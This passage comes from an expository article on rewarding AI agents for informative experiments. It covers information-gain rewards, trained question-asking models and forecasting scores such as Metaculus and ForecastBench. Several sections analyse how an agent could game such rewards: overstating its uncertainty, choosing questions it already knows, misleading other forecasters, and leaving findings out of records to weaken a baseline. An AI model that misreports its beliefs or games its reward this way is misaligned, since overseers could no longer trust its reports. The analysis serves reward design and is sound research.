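3. Ibis0 states its probability for the main hypothesis after each of them, $p_+$ and $p_-$.
4. The program compares the average remaining entropy with the entropy of the current probability $p$:

$$\text{EIG}(d) \approx H(p) - w\,H(p_+) - (1-w)\,H(p_-).$$

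In another version, real results from the training data replaced the simulated ones. The table shows how much the first chosen experiment reduced uncertainty.

| How the agent chose | Average gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| Calculated gain, simulated results | 0.155 |
| Calculated gain, results from the training data | 0.131 |
| Direct request, best model | 0.062 |
| At random | 0.023 |

Ibis0 gave better probabilities than the other models, but when the researchers asked it directly for an experiment, it chose no better than the others.

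Calculation had the largest advantage for genetic variants and for the genes that cancer cells need. For drug effects, the best prompted model was statistically tied with calculation. The comparison also favours the calculated methods, because they used Ibis0's beliefs to choose experiments and the researchers measured every gain with a version of Ibis0. When the researchers instead measured the probability given to the correct answer, the simulation method needed 30% to 40% fewer experiments than random choice to reach a given level, but it was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.

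### Training a model with an information reward

Calculating the information gain before every choice is slow. BED-LLM, which Choudhury and colleagues introduced in 2025, calculates it from a language model's own beliefs. In a test by Kriz and colleagues, BED-LLM took about 40 minutes to play one game of Twenty Questions, while a model they had trained to ask informative questions took 39 seconds. Their method, like Deep Adaptive Design, does the slow calculation during training.

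In Twenty Questions, each question is an experiment and the unknown $\theta$ is the hidden target, such as an animal. Kriz and colleagues built the reward for a question as follows:

1. They fixed a list of 200 animals, all equally likely at the start of a game.
2. The answers so far in the game change these probabilities by Bayes' rule.
3. GPT-5 estimates, for each animal, how likely the answer to the new question is to be "yes", "no" or "maybe".
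4. The program calculates the question's expected information gain from these numbers and pays it to the model.

The question "Is it a mammal?" gets a reward of about 1 bit if half of the remaining animals are mammals, and no reward if all of them are. The reward is an average over the possible answers, so it doesn't depend on which one the model gets.

They trained Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model from Google, to reason in writing and then ask a question. It identified 43.3% of animals that had not been targets in training, while a version rewarded for the gain from the answer it actually received identified 34.0%. Training on animals also improved the model's success with plants, celebrities and countries. For celebrities, though, the version rewarded for actual gains did better, identifying 23.3% compared with 17.3% for the other version.

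Hartmann and colleagues take the beliefs from the model being trained. Their program prompts it to name targets that fit the answers so far, discards those that contradict an answer, and samples 15 of the rest. The program then prompts the same model to estimate how likely a "yes" would be if each target were the correct one, and calculates the expected gain from these estimates. The model also receives 5 points for a correct guess and loses 1 for any other question. Training started with these points alone because the model rarely made specific guesses at first.

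The success rate of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 more than doubled, while the 14-billion-parameter model improved by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Because the method combined two rewards, these results don't show how much the information reward contributed. Kriz and colleagues tried the method on Gemma without the points for guessing, and the trained model did no better than the original unless it reasoned before each question. They suspect the model's beliefs were too inaccurate to provide a good reward.

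Both groups also tested their methods on MediQ, in which a model questions a simulated patient. Hartmann and colleagues used the models they had trained on Twenty Questions. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for the smaller model and hardly changed for the larger one. Kriz and colleagues trained a separate model on games about diseases, then had GPT-5 make a diagnosis from that model's questions and the patient's answers. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% in dermatology and from 84.8% to 90.2% in specialties outside the training games. Each test had fewer than 100 cases, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

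Kriz and colleagues also rewarded models for the information that later questions would bring. This can solve the problem of the locked cover on the device, where turning the key reveals nothing but makes the deciding switch available. In a similar task, the model had to identify one of 32 diseases, and one test gave no information about the disease but showed which of the other tests would work. A model rewarded for one step at a time favoured other tests, and after five tests the results identified the disease in 30.2% of cases. A model rewarded over two steps learned to take the preparatory test, and its results identified the disease in 75.0% of cases. The comparison used one training run for each model. In ordinary Twenty Questions, rewarding later information made much less difference.

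### Experiments on which candidate models disagree

These methods need a list of hypotheses, or a model that can supply them. *ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that creates its hypotheses from the data without a language model. Each hypothesis is a small neural network with a penalty on complexity, so that researchers can see which of its internal variables influence which others.

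ATLAS has to discover how a simulated learner chooses between options that sometimes pay a reward. An experiment is a table that fixes in advance which options will pay on each trial. ATLAS starts with two random experiments and then repeats this cycle:

1. It trains many networks on the data so far, with different penalties on complexity.
2. It selects several networks, favouring those whose settings gave good predictions of data left out of training.
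3. It starts from a random table and flips one entry at a time, keeping each change that makes the selected networks disagree more. It does this from 128 starting tables and takes the best result.
4. It runs the experiment on the learner and adds the learner's choices to the data.

The measure of disagreement among $K$ networks is

$$\frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} (\ell_{ii} - \ell_{ij}),$$

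where $\ell_{ij}$ is the average log score of network $j$ on behaviour simulated by network $i$. It is high when each network predicts its own behaviour much better than the others do. Two networks that represented the rules of the four-switch device would have a disagreement of 0 for the known and coin switches, 0.63 bits for the partial switch and infinity for the deciding switch. This is the same order as for information gain. Éltető and colleagues use the measure as an approximation to that gain, but the numbers can differ greatly, since no experiment can provide more than 1 bit about which of two rules applies.

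In tests with two kinds of learner, ATLAS needed a tenth to a fifth as many experiments as random choice to reach similar results. It also did at least as well as experiments designed by experts. Some of its designs were unusual. To distinguish two learners that differed only in learning speed, it had the options give rewards in alternating blocks but withheld a single reward within the pattern. All ten independent runs of the design program included this omission.

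The researchers had programmed the learners, so they could check whether ATLAS recovered the correct structure as well as the correct predictions. *Model Discovery Agent*, another system that runs its own experiments, checks only the predictions.

### How wrong beliefs mislead the choice

Éltető and colleagues cite studies in which random experiments beat carefully selected ones because the candidate models were wrong. ATLAS reduces this risk by training new networks after every experiment, but its hypotheses are still limited to those its type of network can represent.

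Kriz and colleagues measured the effect of a poor list of hypotheses by training one model with 100 mammals and another with 100 varied animals. The first model got no reward in training for asking "Is it a mammal?", so training did not encourage that question. When the target could be any animal, the first model succeeded in 16.7% of games and the second in 41.3%. The first model did worse than the second even when the target was a mammal.

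An agent with a good list can still give the evidence too much weight. Igoe and colleagues compared changes in models' stated probabilities with the changes that the true answers justified, both in log-odds. Every model they tested overreacted on average. The untrained Qwen3, answering without reasoning, changed its log-odds by about eight times the justified amount. One version of Ibis0 changed them by close to the right amount. Another gave the most accurate probabilities overall but still overreacted by a factor of about 2.4. The researchers used that version to measure the gains in the table above, so the true gains may be smaller.

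If an agent using the device overreacted to evidence eightfold, it would become 99% sure of rule A after the partial switch lit the lamp once, when it should be 64% sure. It would also calculate an expected gain of 0.95 bits for that switch, when the correct value is 0.147. It would therefore see little difference between the partial and deciding switches and have little reason to continue after one press.

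In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) measured the effects of such errors. In their ProteinWorld task, a model has to identify an invented protein from eight possible classes. It receives the prior and all the probabilities linking the classes to the results of six tests. In each of six rounds, it chooses tests and states its beliefs. The researchers compared it with a program that applied Bayes' rule and chose its own tests, and ran a similar comparison on Twenty Questions.

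Without reasoning, all five models gave the correct answer a final probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the comparison program did, in both tasks. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B matched the program in ProteinWorld, and its beliefs in Twenty Questions stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers. In a harder version of ProteinWorld, no formula gives the exact probabilities. Models identified the need for a simulation, but when they couldn't run one, they sometimes made up its output. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the program.

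Modern models can therefore update well when a problem states all the probabilities, but real evidence seldom comes with stated probabilities. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted to the biology results even though Igoe and colleagues had set both to a high level of reasoning.

Models also contradict themselves between conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked three models about related future events, such as a film's rating passing different thresholds. When they asked about each event in a separate chat, most sets of answers broke a basic rule of probability, such as by rating a narrower event more likely than a broader one that included it. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of cases and Gemma-4-31B in one case out of 30. A program that combines answers from many separate requests, like Hartmann and colleagues' program, could carry such contradictions into the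 gain it calculates.

### Overstating uncertainty to earn more

These errors are accidental, but an information reward can also give an agent a reason to misstate its beliefs. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that the device follows rule A. The designer asks for the agent's belief, the agent presses the deciding switch, and the designer correctly updates the stated belief on the result. The designer then pays the agent either the fall in entropy or the KL divergence of the new belief from the old one. The table gives the payment the agent expects, based on its true belief.

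| Stated belief in rule A | Fall in entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (honest) | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 4.11 |

If the payment is the fall in entropy, the agent does best by claiming to have no idea which rule is true. If it is the KL divergence, the agent earns more by claiming to be confident of the rule it thinks is false, and the payment has no upper limit. Claiming only a 0.1% belief in the rule it thinks is true would earn it about 9.5 bits on average. An agent that already knew the rule for certain could also collect these payments, so the reward would again favour an experiment with a known result.

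Kriz and colleagues derived a formula that gives the size of this distortion, although they were studying a different problem, in which the training targets come from a narrower set than the list behind the reward. Let $q$ be the correct probabilities and $p$ those used to calculate the payment. A payment for the information actually gained then averages

$$\text{EIG}_q(d) + D(q(y \mid d) \,\|\, p(y \mid d)).$$

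For an agent that claims 5%, this is 0.29 + 3.82 = 4.11 bits. The log score would impose the second term, 3.82 bits, as a loss for the same false prediction, but here the agent receives it as a bonus.

A designer can limit the distortion by requiring the agent to start each round with the belief it held at the end of the previous one. The reductions in entropy then add up to the initial uncertainty minus the final uncertainty, so the agent can't collect another bit by claiming to have forgotten the rule. It can still overstate its initial uncertainty. If it also writes its own list of hypotheses, it could start with 1,024 instead of two and earn up to 10 bits by ruling out hypotheses it never took seriously.

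Kriz and colleagues keep both the list of animals and the estimated answers outside the model being trained. This prevents dishonest reporting, though they chose it for a different reason. They argue that if the model supplied the beliefs, each training step would change both its questions and the standard used to score them. The drawback of using fixed outside beliefs is that the reward measures what a question would teach someone who holds them, which may differ from what the model would learn.

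In Hartmann and colleagues' method, the beliefs do come from the model in training, and the main text of the paper does not discuss this risk. The training procedure gives some protection. It compares eight questions asked from the same point in a game and scores them all with the model's beliefs at that point, so exaggerated uncertainty about the target gives no question an advantage. But the scores also depend on the model's own estimates of the answers. A question scores well if the model confidently predicts "yes" for half of the possible targets and "no" for the rest, even if many of those predictions are wrong. Training could therefore favour questions on which the model is confidently mistaken. If the model instead had to state its uncertainty as part of each attempt, attempts that exaggerated it would score higher, and training would reinforce them.

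Igoe and colleagues trained Ibis0 to state accurate probabilities by scoring it against known outcomes, and only then used those probabilities to choose experiments. They never rewarded Ibis0 for information gain, which could have trained it to overstate its uncertainty. This approach requires a large set of hypotheses that the designer already knows to be true or false.

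## Scoring predictions against a baseline

Rewards for information depend on someone's probabilities for the hypotheses, which may be wrong or dishonest. A designer can avoid asking for these probabilities by paying for predictions as before, minus the score that a reference prediction, called the baseline, gets on the same question. An agent then earns nothing for predicting that the known switch will light the lamp if the baseline predicts it too. But the agent can still earn steadily from questions whose answers it knows but are missing from the baseline.

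### Why honesty remains the best policy

Suppose an agent believes $p$, states $q$, and faces the baseline $b$. Under the log score, it receives $\log_2 q(y) - \log_2 b(y)$ if result $y$ occurs. By its own beliefs, it expects

$$\sum_y p(y) \log_2 \frac{q(y)}{b(y)} = D(p \,\|\, b) - D(p \,\|\, q).$$

If the baseline doesn't depend on the agent's report, the report affects only the last term, so the agent still gets its best expected score by reporting its true beliefs, as with the raw log score. The same holds for any proper scoring rule, because subtracting a number the agent can't influence doesn't change which report is best.

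An honest agent expects to earn $D(p \,\|\, b)$, the KL divergence from its prediction to the baseline, so it expects to earn nothing on a question where the two agree. Under the Brier score, the expected payment for a yes-or-no question is $(p-b)^2$, where $p$ and $b$ are the probabilities that the agent and the baseline assign to yes.

The agent's actual earnings also depend on whether it is right. If the true frequencies are $t$, the average log payment is $D(t \,\|\, b) - D(t \,\|\, q)$, so the agent profits on average only if its forecast is closer to the truth than the baseline is. This builds in something like Popper's demand for risky predictions, with the baseline representing what people without the theory would expect.

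A baseline matters only when agents answer different questions. If everyone answers the same question, subtracting the same number from every score leaves the order unchanged. The baseline would cancel out in the training method that Turtel and colleagues used, which compares forecasts of the same event.

### The four switches again

The table gives the expected log payment, in bits, for an agent that has learned the device follows rule A. The first baseline gives every result a 50% chance. The second is the forecast of someone who knows how the switches work under each rule but not which rule applies.

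| Switch | Agent's forecast of a lit lamp | Payment against 50% | Informed baseline | Payment against informed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Coin | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Deciding | 100% | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| Partial | 90% | 0.531 | 70% | 0.168 |

The flat baseline doesn't remove the incentive to choose easy experiments. On a yes-or-no question, it adds one bit to every log score, so it ranks the switches the same way the raw score does. Over ten rounds, an agent that doesn't know the rule at first would score 10 bits with the known switch but only 9 with the deciding switch, because it has to guess the result of its first press.

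With the informed baseline, pressing the known switch scores zero. An agent that doesn't yet know the rule makes the same forecasts as the baseline, so it expects to score zero on the first press of any switch. If it plans only one round ahead, it has no reason to prefer one switch to another. If it plans ten rounds ahead, it expects 9 bits from pressing the deciding switch every time, 0.7 bits from the partial switch and zero from the other two. Under the raw log score, the same agent pressed the known switch all ten times and never learned the rule.

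When an agent knows the rule, its average payment against the informed baseline equals the switch's expected information gain. For the partial switch, the payment is 0.168 bits under rule A and 0.126 bits under rule B, an average of 0.147 bits.

The agent spends nine of its ten rounds on an experiment whose result it already knows. Under baseline scoring, the most profitable experiments are those whose results are certain to the agent but uncertain according to the baseline. Whether this matters depends on where the baseline comes from and how often the designer updates it.

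### Tornadoes and skill scores

Weather forecasters faced the problem of easy questions in the nineteenth century. In 1884, John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts. He predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He predicted no tornado the other 2,703 times and was wrong 23 times. Overall, 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. The geologist Grove Karl Gilbert soon pointed out that always predicting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

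Finley nevertheless had some skill at predicting tornadoes. They occurred in 28% of the cases where he predicted one and in 0.85% of the others. If he had stated those two percentages instead of "yes" and "no", his average Brier score would have been 0.0153. Always stating the overall frequency of 1.8% would have given a worse score of 0.0179. These percentages are known only in hindsight, but they show that comparing forecasts with a baseline can reveal skill that the share of correct forecasts hides.

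Meteorologists usually report such comparisons as a skill score, which divides the forecaster's error by the baseline's:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecaster's Brier score}}{\text{baseline's Brier score}}.$$

Finley's hypothetical percentages would have a skill of 14%. The ratio is easy to interpret because 100% is perfect and zero is no better than the baseline. But in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that skill scores of this form can reward dishonest forecasts, even though the Brier score is proper.

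The partial switch shows why. The informed baseline gives a lit lamp a 70% chance, so its squared error is 0.09 if the lamp lights and 0.49 if it stays dark. Dividing by these numbers makes an error count more than five times as much when the lamp lights as when it stays dark. An agent that knows rule A and honestly states 90% has an expected skill of 0.73, but it would get 0.80 by stating 98%. Subtraction gives both errors the same weight, so it doesn't reward this exaggeration.

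The distortion shrinks if the designer sums the errors across many questions before dividing, because any single result then hardly changes the denominator. Rewarding each experiment separately leaves the distortion in place.

### Chance and other forecasters as baselines

The Baseline score on Metaculus uses a flat baseline. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) gives the formula for yes-or-no questions as $100 \log_2(p/0.5)$, where $p$ is the probability given to the actual outcome. This is the flat-baseline payment from the table, multiplied by 100. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance expects 28 points for reporting 80%, 21 for reporting 90% and −34 for reporting 99%.

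The score is scaled by the number of options, so a perfect forecast earns 100 points whether the question has two options or eight. Without this scaling, it would earn 1 bit on a two-option question and 3 bits on an eight-option one, and forecasters would have a reason to seek out questions with many options. But a forecaster can still earn nearly 100 points by answering a question that is almost settled.

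The Peer score deals with easy questions by using the other forecasters as the baseline. It is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. If everybody gives the correct answer a 99% chance, everybody gets zero. The Peer scores on any question add up to zero, so people can gain only by forecasting better than someone else.

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) examines what such scores encourage people to do, starting with forecasters who want a low average Brier score. A forecaster with an average of 0.09 should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. If the true probability is 20%, for example, their expected score is 0.16, which would make their average worse.

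Comparing the score with the community's forecast doesn't remove this incentive if the platform still averages the results. Suppose the community gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows for certain that it won't happen. Forecasting 0% improves on the community's score by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observed that good forecasters beat the community by about 0.05 on average, so this perfect forecast would lower a good forecaster's average. If the platform adds up the differences instead, every improvement raises the forecaster's score.

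Summing the scores, however, gives forecasters a reason to answer every question, including those on which they have no opinion. Suppose two people give an event chances of 20% and 60%, and a third copies their average of 40%. If the event happens, the copier's Brier score is 0.36 and the others average 0.40. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.16 and 0.20. The copier beats their average score by 0.04 in both cases without knowing anything about the event.

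This happens because the platform averages the other people's scores, and an averaged forecast scores better than the average of the individual scores. For example, Metaculus reports that its Community Prediction, a median of users' forecasts, has a positive Peer score. To discourage copying, Metaculus hides the Community Prediction at the start of many tournament questions. A designer can remove the gain by combining the other forecasts before scoring them, so that a copier gets exactly zero.

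### Making the other forecasts worse

When the baseline comes from other people's forecasts, a forecaster can gain by making the baseline worse. The crudest method Sempere and Lawsen describe is to open many puppet accounts and submit bad forecasts from them. Suppose a forecaster and ten others all give an event an 80% chance, so everyone's Peer score is zero. If the forecaster adds ten puppets that say 1%, their own expected Peer score rises to 159. The formula is still proper, since the forecaster does best by reporting 80% from the main account, but they now earn a large reward for making the same forecast as the ten others.

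Forecasters can also keep what they know to themselves. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster who commented less often after realizing that sharing information wasn't rewarded. Nine of the top ten forecasters on the leaderboard commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they answered. The scoring may have discouraged them, or they may have commented rarely because writing comments takes time.

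Some people may go further and publish false information. In 2017, an unknown group calling itself Delphi Analytica released a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator. On PredictIt, a betting market, the price of a bet on the senator fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. The political scientist Michael McDonald thought the group mainly wanted to fool journalists, but anyone who had bet on the price falling could have made money.

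Sempere and Lawsen found two further incentives to misreport. One arose on Good Judgment Open and related sites, where a forecaster's score averaged their errors over the time the question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise the question closes with a "no" after a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks determine the whole score, but if it doesn't, they determine only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% gets the best expected score by stating 74% in those two weeks. As with the ratio of Brier scores, the outcome determines how heavily an error counts. Subtracting the community's score doesn't remove the incentive.

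Prizes can also give forecasters an incentive to distort their forecasts. In a simulated tournament with five questions and 30 opponents, a perfect forecaster who reported honestly finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting two of the five forecasts raised this to 17.3%.

The current rules on Metaculus deal with some of these problems. If a question resolves early, the remaining days still count, with a score of zero, so the result doesn't change the weight of the earlier days. Since March 2024, tournaments have ranked people by the sum of their Peer scores and given them no points for questions they skip. Each person's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Squaring still rewards risk, because a certain total of 10 becomes 100 when squared, while an even chance of 0 or 20 becomes 200 on average. Metaculus describes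 the method as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions.

### Market prices as a baseline

ForecastBench, a test of how well language models forecast, uses a baseline to compare models that answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and publishes 500 new questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms, and half from databases on topics such as prices and conflicts.

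At first the benchmark used raw Brier scores. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that this worked only while everyone answered the same questions. They replaced it with a difficulty-adjusted score:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{Brier score} - \gamma + \bar\gamma.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the difficulty of the question and $\bar\gamma$ is the average difficulty. For a market question, $\gamma$ is the squared error of the market's forecast, so the first two terms are the relative Brier score with the market price as the baseline. Database questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from how well all the forecasters did.

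In March 2026, the benchmark changed its headline figure to the Brier Index, which is $100 \times (1 - \sqrt{B})$ for an average adjusted score of $B$. Always forecasting 50% gives an index of about 50, and perfect forecasts give 100. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) claimed that the index was strictly proper because it preserves the order of Brier scores. A reader objected that the index is not strictly proper, and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error.

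On a single unadjusted question, the index is 100 minus the gap between forecast and outcome in percentage points. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 58 for reporting 70% and 70 for reporting 100%. Kevin Murphy notes that the index approaches properness as the number of questions grows. The index is reasonable for presenting results from hundreds of questions, but paying an agent by it after each experiment would teach the agent to exaggerate.

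Many participants see a market price before they answer, and copying it works well. Bastani and colleagues found that forecasts from GPT-4.5, the best language model on market questions at the time, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. It repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst Dominus calculated how much information forecasters added to the market price. The analysis covers 527 sets of forecasts, most of them from AI systems. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. In separate tests, one AI system, Cassi, and the median of a group of expert human forecasters did beat the market.

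The baseline in this comparison uses the price on the day forecasts are due, which is about ten days newer than the price in the participants' instructions. The older prices had an average squared error of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the newer ones, so a participant who copied the price in the instructions would score slightly worse than the baseline. By Dominus's calculation, copying that price gives a Brier Index of 70.9. The benchmark's own test models reached only 68.1 when they were given the price, and 51.5 when they weren't.

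Using the market price as the baseline also doesn't make all questions equally attractive. Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market when its price was close to 50%. Their performance relative to the market differed by 0.035 between these questions and those priced near 0% or 100%, twice the expert group's average lead over the market. A forecaster who could choose questions would have a reason to prefer the uncertain ones. ForecastBench limits this selection by requiring forecasts on 95% of the questions and filling in missing forecasts with 50%.

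### The last forecast as the baseline

In 2003, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a market scoring rule, which uses the most recent forecast as the baseline. There is one public forecast at any time, and anyone may replace it. When the result is known, each person receives the score of their forecast minus the score of the one they replaced.

If the public forecast moves from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, and the event happens, the log payments are 0.68 and 0.25 bits. Their sum is $\log_2(0.95/0.5) = 0.93$ bits, because the 80% forecast cancels. The sponsor's total cost therefore depends only on the first and last forecasts. For a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, the cost is at most 1 bit, however many people take part.

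A designer could adapt this to repeated experiments by using the last forecast for each switch as the baseline for its next press. On the first press of the deciding switch, the agent agrees with the opening forecast of 50% and earns nothing. It then knows the rule, changes the forecast to match, and earns 1 bit on the second press. From the third press onwards, the baseline is as good as the agent's forecast, so the agent earns nothing more. Its total is 1 bit, which equals the switch's expected information gain. Against a fixed baseline, it would earn 9 bits over ten rounds. To earn more than 1 bit, the agent now has to find another switch with an inaccurate forecast.

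This resembles the one-step learning progress described earlier, except that the new forecast has to predict a fresh result.

The proof that honest reporting is the best policy no longer applies, because each of the agent's reports becomes its next baseline. If the agent states a bad forecast for a switch, it loses on that press and, on average, gains the same amount on the next press by correcting the forecast. It therefore has no reason to report accurately until its last press of that switch.

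If other people take part, an agent may even profit from misleading them. Suppose the question is whether the deciding switch will light the lamp, and the agent knows that it will. It would earn 1 bit by moving the forecast from 50% to 100%. If it moves the forecast to 10% instead, others may take this as evidence and lower the forecast further, to 1%. The agent can then raise it to 100%. It loses 2.32 bits on its first move and gains 6.64 on its second, for a profit of 4.32 bits. This works only if the others trust the first move and the agent gets another turn before the question closes.

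### Payment for evidence against a null hypothesis

A baseline can also represent the claim that there is nothing to discover. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) studies a regulator that rewards a drug company according to the results of the company's own trial. The company pays a fee to enter, collects data in rounds, and can stop at any time. The regulator wants to make sure a company whose drug doesn't work can't profit on average, whatever stopping rule it uses.

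They proved that a contract with a single payment at the end has this property exactly when the reward divided by the fee is an e-process. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is never negative and, under the null hypothesis (here, that the drug doesn't work), averages at most 1 no matter when the company stops.

One way to build such a measure is to multiply the ratios $p(y)/b(y)$ from each round, where $p$ is the company's forecast and $b$ is the forecast under the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, each ratio averages $\sum_y b(y)\,p(y)/b(y) = 1$. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the payments against the baseline $b$, so the two schemes measure the same evidence.

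Chugg and colleagues give an example with a treatment that succeeds 70% of the time, where the null hypothesis allows at most 50%. The bet with the fastest long-run growth multiplies the reward by 1.4 after each success and by 0.6 after each failure. These are the ratios 0.7/0.5 and 0.3/0.5, so this bet is the same as an honest forecast. The logarithm of the reward grows by 0.119 bits per patient on average, which is the KL divergence between 70% and 50%.

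The choice of null hypothesis matters as much as the choice of baseline. Suppose an agent has a switch it knows always lights the lamp. If the null hypothesis is that every switch lights the lamp half the time, the agent can press this switch ten times and collect 1,024 times its fee. It only gets its fee back if the null hypothesis is that this switch always lights the lamp.

The contract protects the regulator, but it doesn't guarantee honest forecasts. The company receives the product of the ratios, not its logarithm. If the company cares only about its average reward, its best strategy is to bet everything on success each time. That multiplies its reward by an average of 1.4 per patient, compared with 1.16 for the honest forecast, even though a single failure would leave it with nothing. An honest forecast is best for a company that values the logarithm of its final reward and doesn't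 mind waiting.

The regulator may also want to pay in instalments that it can't take back. If so, it can set milestones in advance and pay when the evidence first reaches each one. Under the null hypothesis, the evidence has at most a 1-in-8 chance of ever reaching 8, so paying eight times the fee at that level costs the regulator no more than the fee on average. In simulations with a company that valued each payment 10% less for every round of delay, the honest forecast earned the company as little as 63% of the best possible value, while a bolder bet, equivalent to overstating the chance of success, earned it 87%.

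### What an agent can still exploit

Scoring against a baseline rewards an agent for knowing more than the baseline, whether it has just learned the rule or already knew it. Against the fixed informed baseline, an agent that already knows the rule earns 10 bits from ten presses of the deciding switch, while one that has to discover it earns 9. That may suit someone who wants accurate forecasts, but a designer who wants to encourage investigation would be giving the larger reward to the agent that investigates less. An information reward, calculated from honest beliefs, would give the second agent 1 bit and the first nothing.

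The payment is also highest where the baseline predicts worst, which may have little to do with what the designer wants to know. Suppose the device had the fifth switch described earlier, which displays one of 1,024 serial numbers. After reading the number once, the agent could earn 10 bits on every further press by predicting it. The agent can also earn bits on random results. If the baseline wrongly gives the coin switch a 90% chance of lighting the lamp, an agent that knows the switch is fair earns an average of 0.737 bits per press. If the baseline gives a possible result a probability of zero, the payment has no limit. Metaculus avoids this by keeping all yes-or-no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

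An agent that looks for disagreement with the baseline will also find questions on which it is wrong. It expects a profit on each, because $D(p \,\|\, b)$ is calculated from its own beliefs, but its actual payments may be negative. Training on those payments would discourage such choices. The most reliable income would come from questions on which the agent had already beaten the baseline, so training would favour asking them again.

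If the baseline is a program that learns from the agent's records, the agent could weaken it by filling the records with presses of the known switch and leaving out what it finds out about the deciding switch. The designer can prevent this by recording every experiment automatically and updating the baseline after each one. But if the baseline then contains everything the agent knows, the agent can't expect any forecast to beat it and has no reason to prefer one experiment to another.

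The designer therefore has to let the baseline lag behind the agent for a while, and limit how often the agent can profit from the same gap between them. Carrying forecasts over from one press to the next does this, but it weakens the incentive for honesty. The designer could instead keep the baseline fixed and have someone else choose the questions, so that the agent can't return to the ones that pay best.

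## Letting someone else choose the question

The designer can take the choice of questions away from the agent by having outsiders set a test, picking the experiment at random, or letting rivals agree on it.

### An outside test

In the simplest arrangement, the agent experiments freely but earns nothing for it:

1. The agent runs whatever experiments it likes, within a budget. Nobody scores its predictions of their results.
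2. An examiner asks questions that the agent did not choose, such as whether the deciding switch will light the lamp.
3. The agent states a probability for each possible answer.
4. The examiner finds out the answers and pays the agent by a proper scoring rule.

Call the answer to the test question $t$. An honest agent that has run no experiments expects a log score of $-H(p(t))$. If it first runs experiment $d$ and sees result $y$, it expects $-H(p(t \mid y, d))$. Averaged over the possible results, the experiment raises its expected score by

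$$H(p(t)) - \sum_y p(y \mid d)\, H(p(t \mid y, d)).$$

This is the formula for expected information gain, with the answer $t$ in place of the hypothesis $\theta$, so an experiment's value to the agent equals the information its result carries about the test. The designer doesn't have to ask for the agent's beliefs about the rule, which the agent could misstate, because the examiner rewards only forecasts that can be checked.

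The table shows how many bits one press of each switch adds to the agent's expected test score. In the last column, the examiner asks about all four switches and adds up the scores.

| Switch pressed beforehand | Test on the deciding switch | Test on the partial switch | Test on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deciding | 1 | 0.147 | 1.147 |
| Partial | 0.147 | 0.025 | 0.172 |

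When the test is the deciding switch, its answer reveals the rule, so the values equal the expected information gain about the rule. The ranking is the same in the other two columns. The total of 1.147 bits exceeds the 1 bit needed to identify the rule because the agent uses the same knowledge on two questions. WhatWorkedBench, described at the start, uses this arrangement. Its agents choose what to measure but must then predict every combination of options.

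The weakness is that the agent learns only what it expects the examiner to ask about. If the examiner announced a single question, the agent could run that one experiment and ignore the rest of the device. Examiners therefore do better to keep the questions secret and draw them from a wide range. If the agent sees a 1% chance of being asked for the device's serial number, which is one of 1,024 possible numbers, reading it is worth 0.1 bits, so the agent will read it if it has a spare press.

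An outside test can also expose a mistake that the agent had no reason to look for. Suppose the device follows rule C, which the agent hasn't considered, and one press of the deciding switch has made the agent wrongly certain of rule A. If the examiner asks about the partial switch, the agent gives a 90% chance that the lamp will light, and scores −3.32 bits when it stays dark. After a few such scores, the designer could tell that something was wrong with the agent's hypotheses.

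### The protein-structure contest

The best-known outside test in science is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which John Moult and other biologists started in 1994 and have held every two years since. Contestants predict the shape a protein folds into from the sequence of amino acids in its chain.

The organizers, not the contestants, supply the proteins. They ask for them from laboratories that have just determined a protein's structure, or soon will, but have not published it. The organizers release the sequences, and the contestants submit predictions before the structures become public. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory results without knowing who made each one. Contestants can prepare however they like, and most now train their programs on the public archive of known structures.

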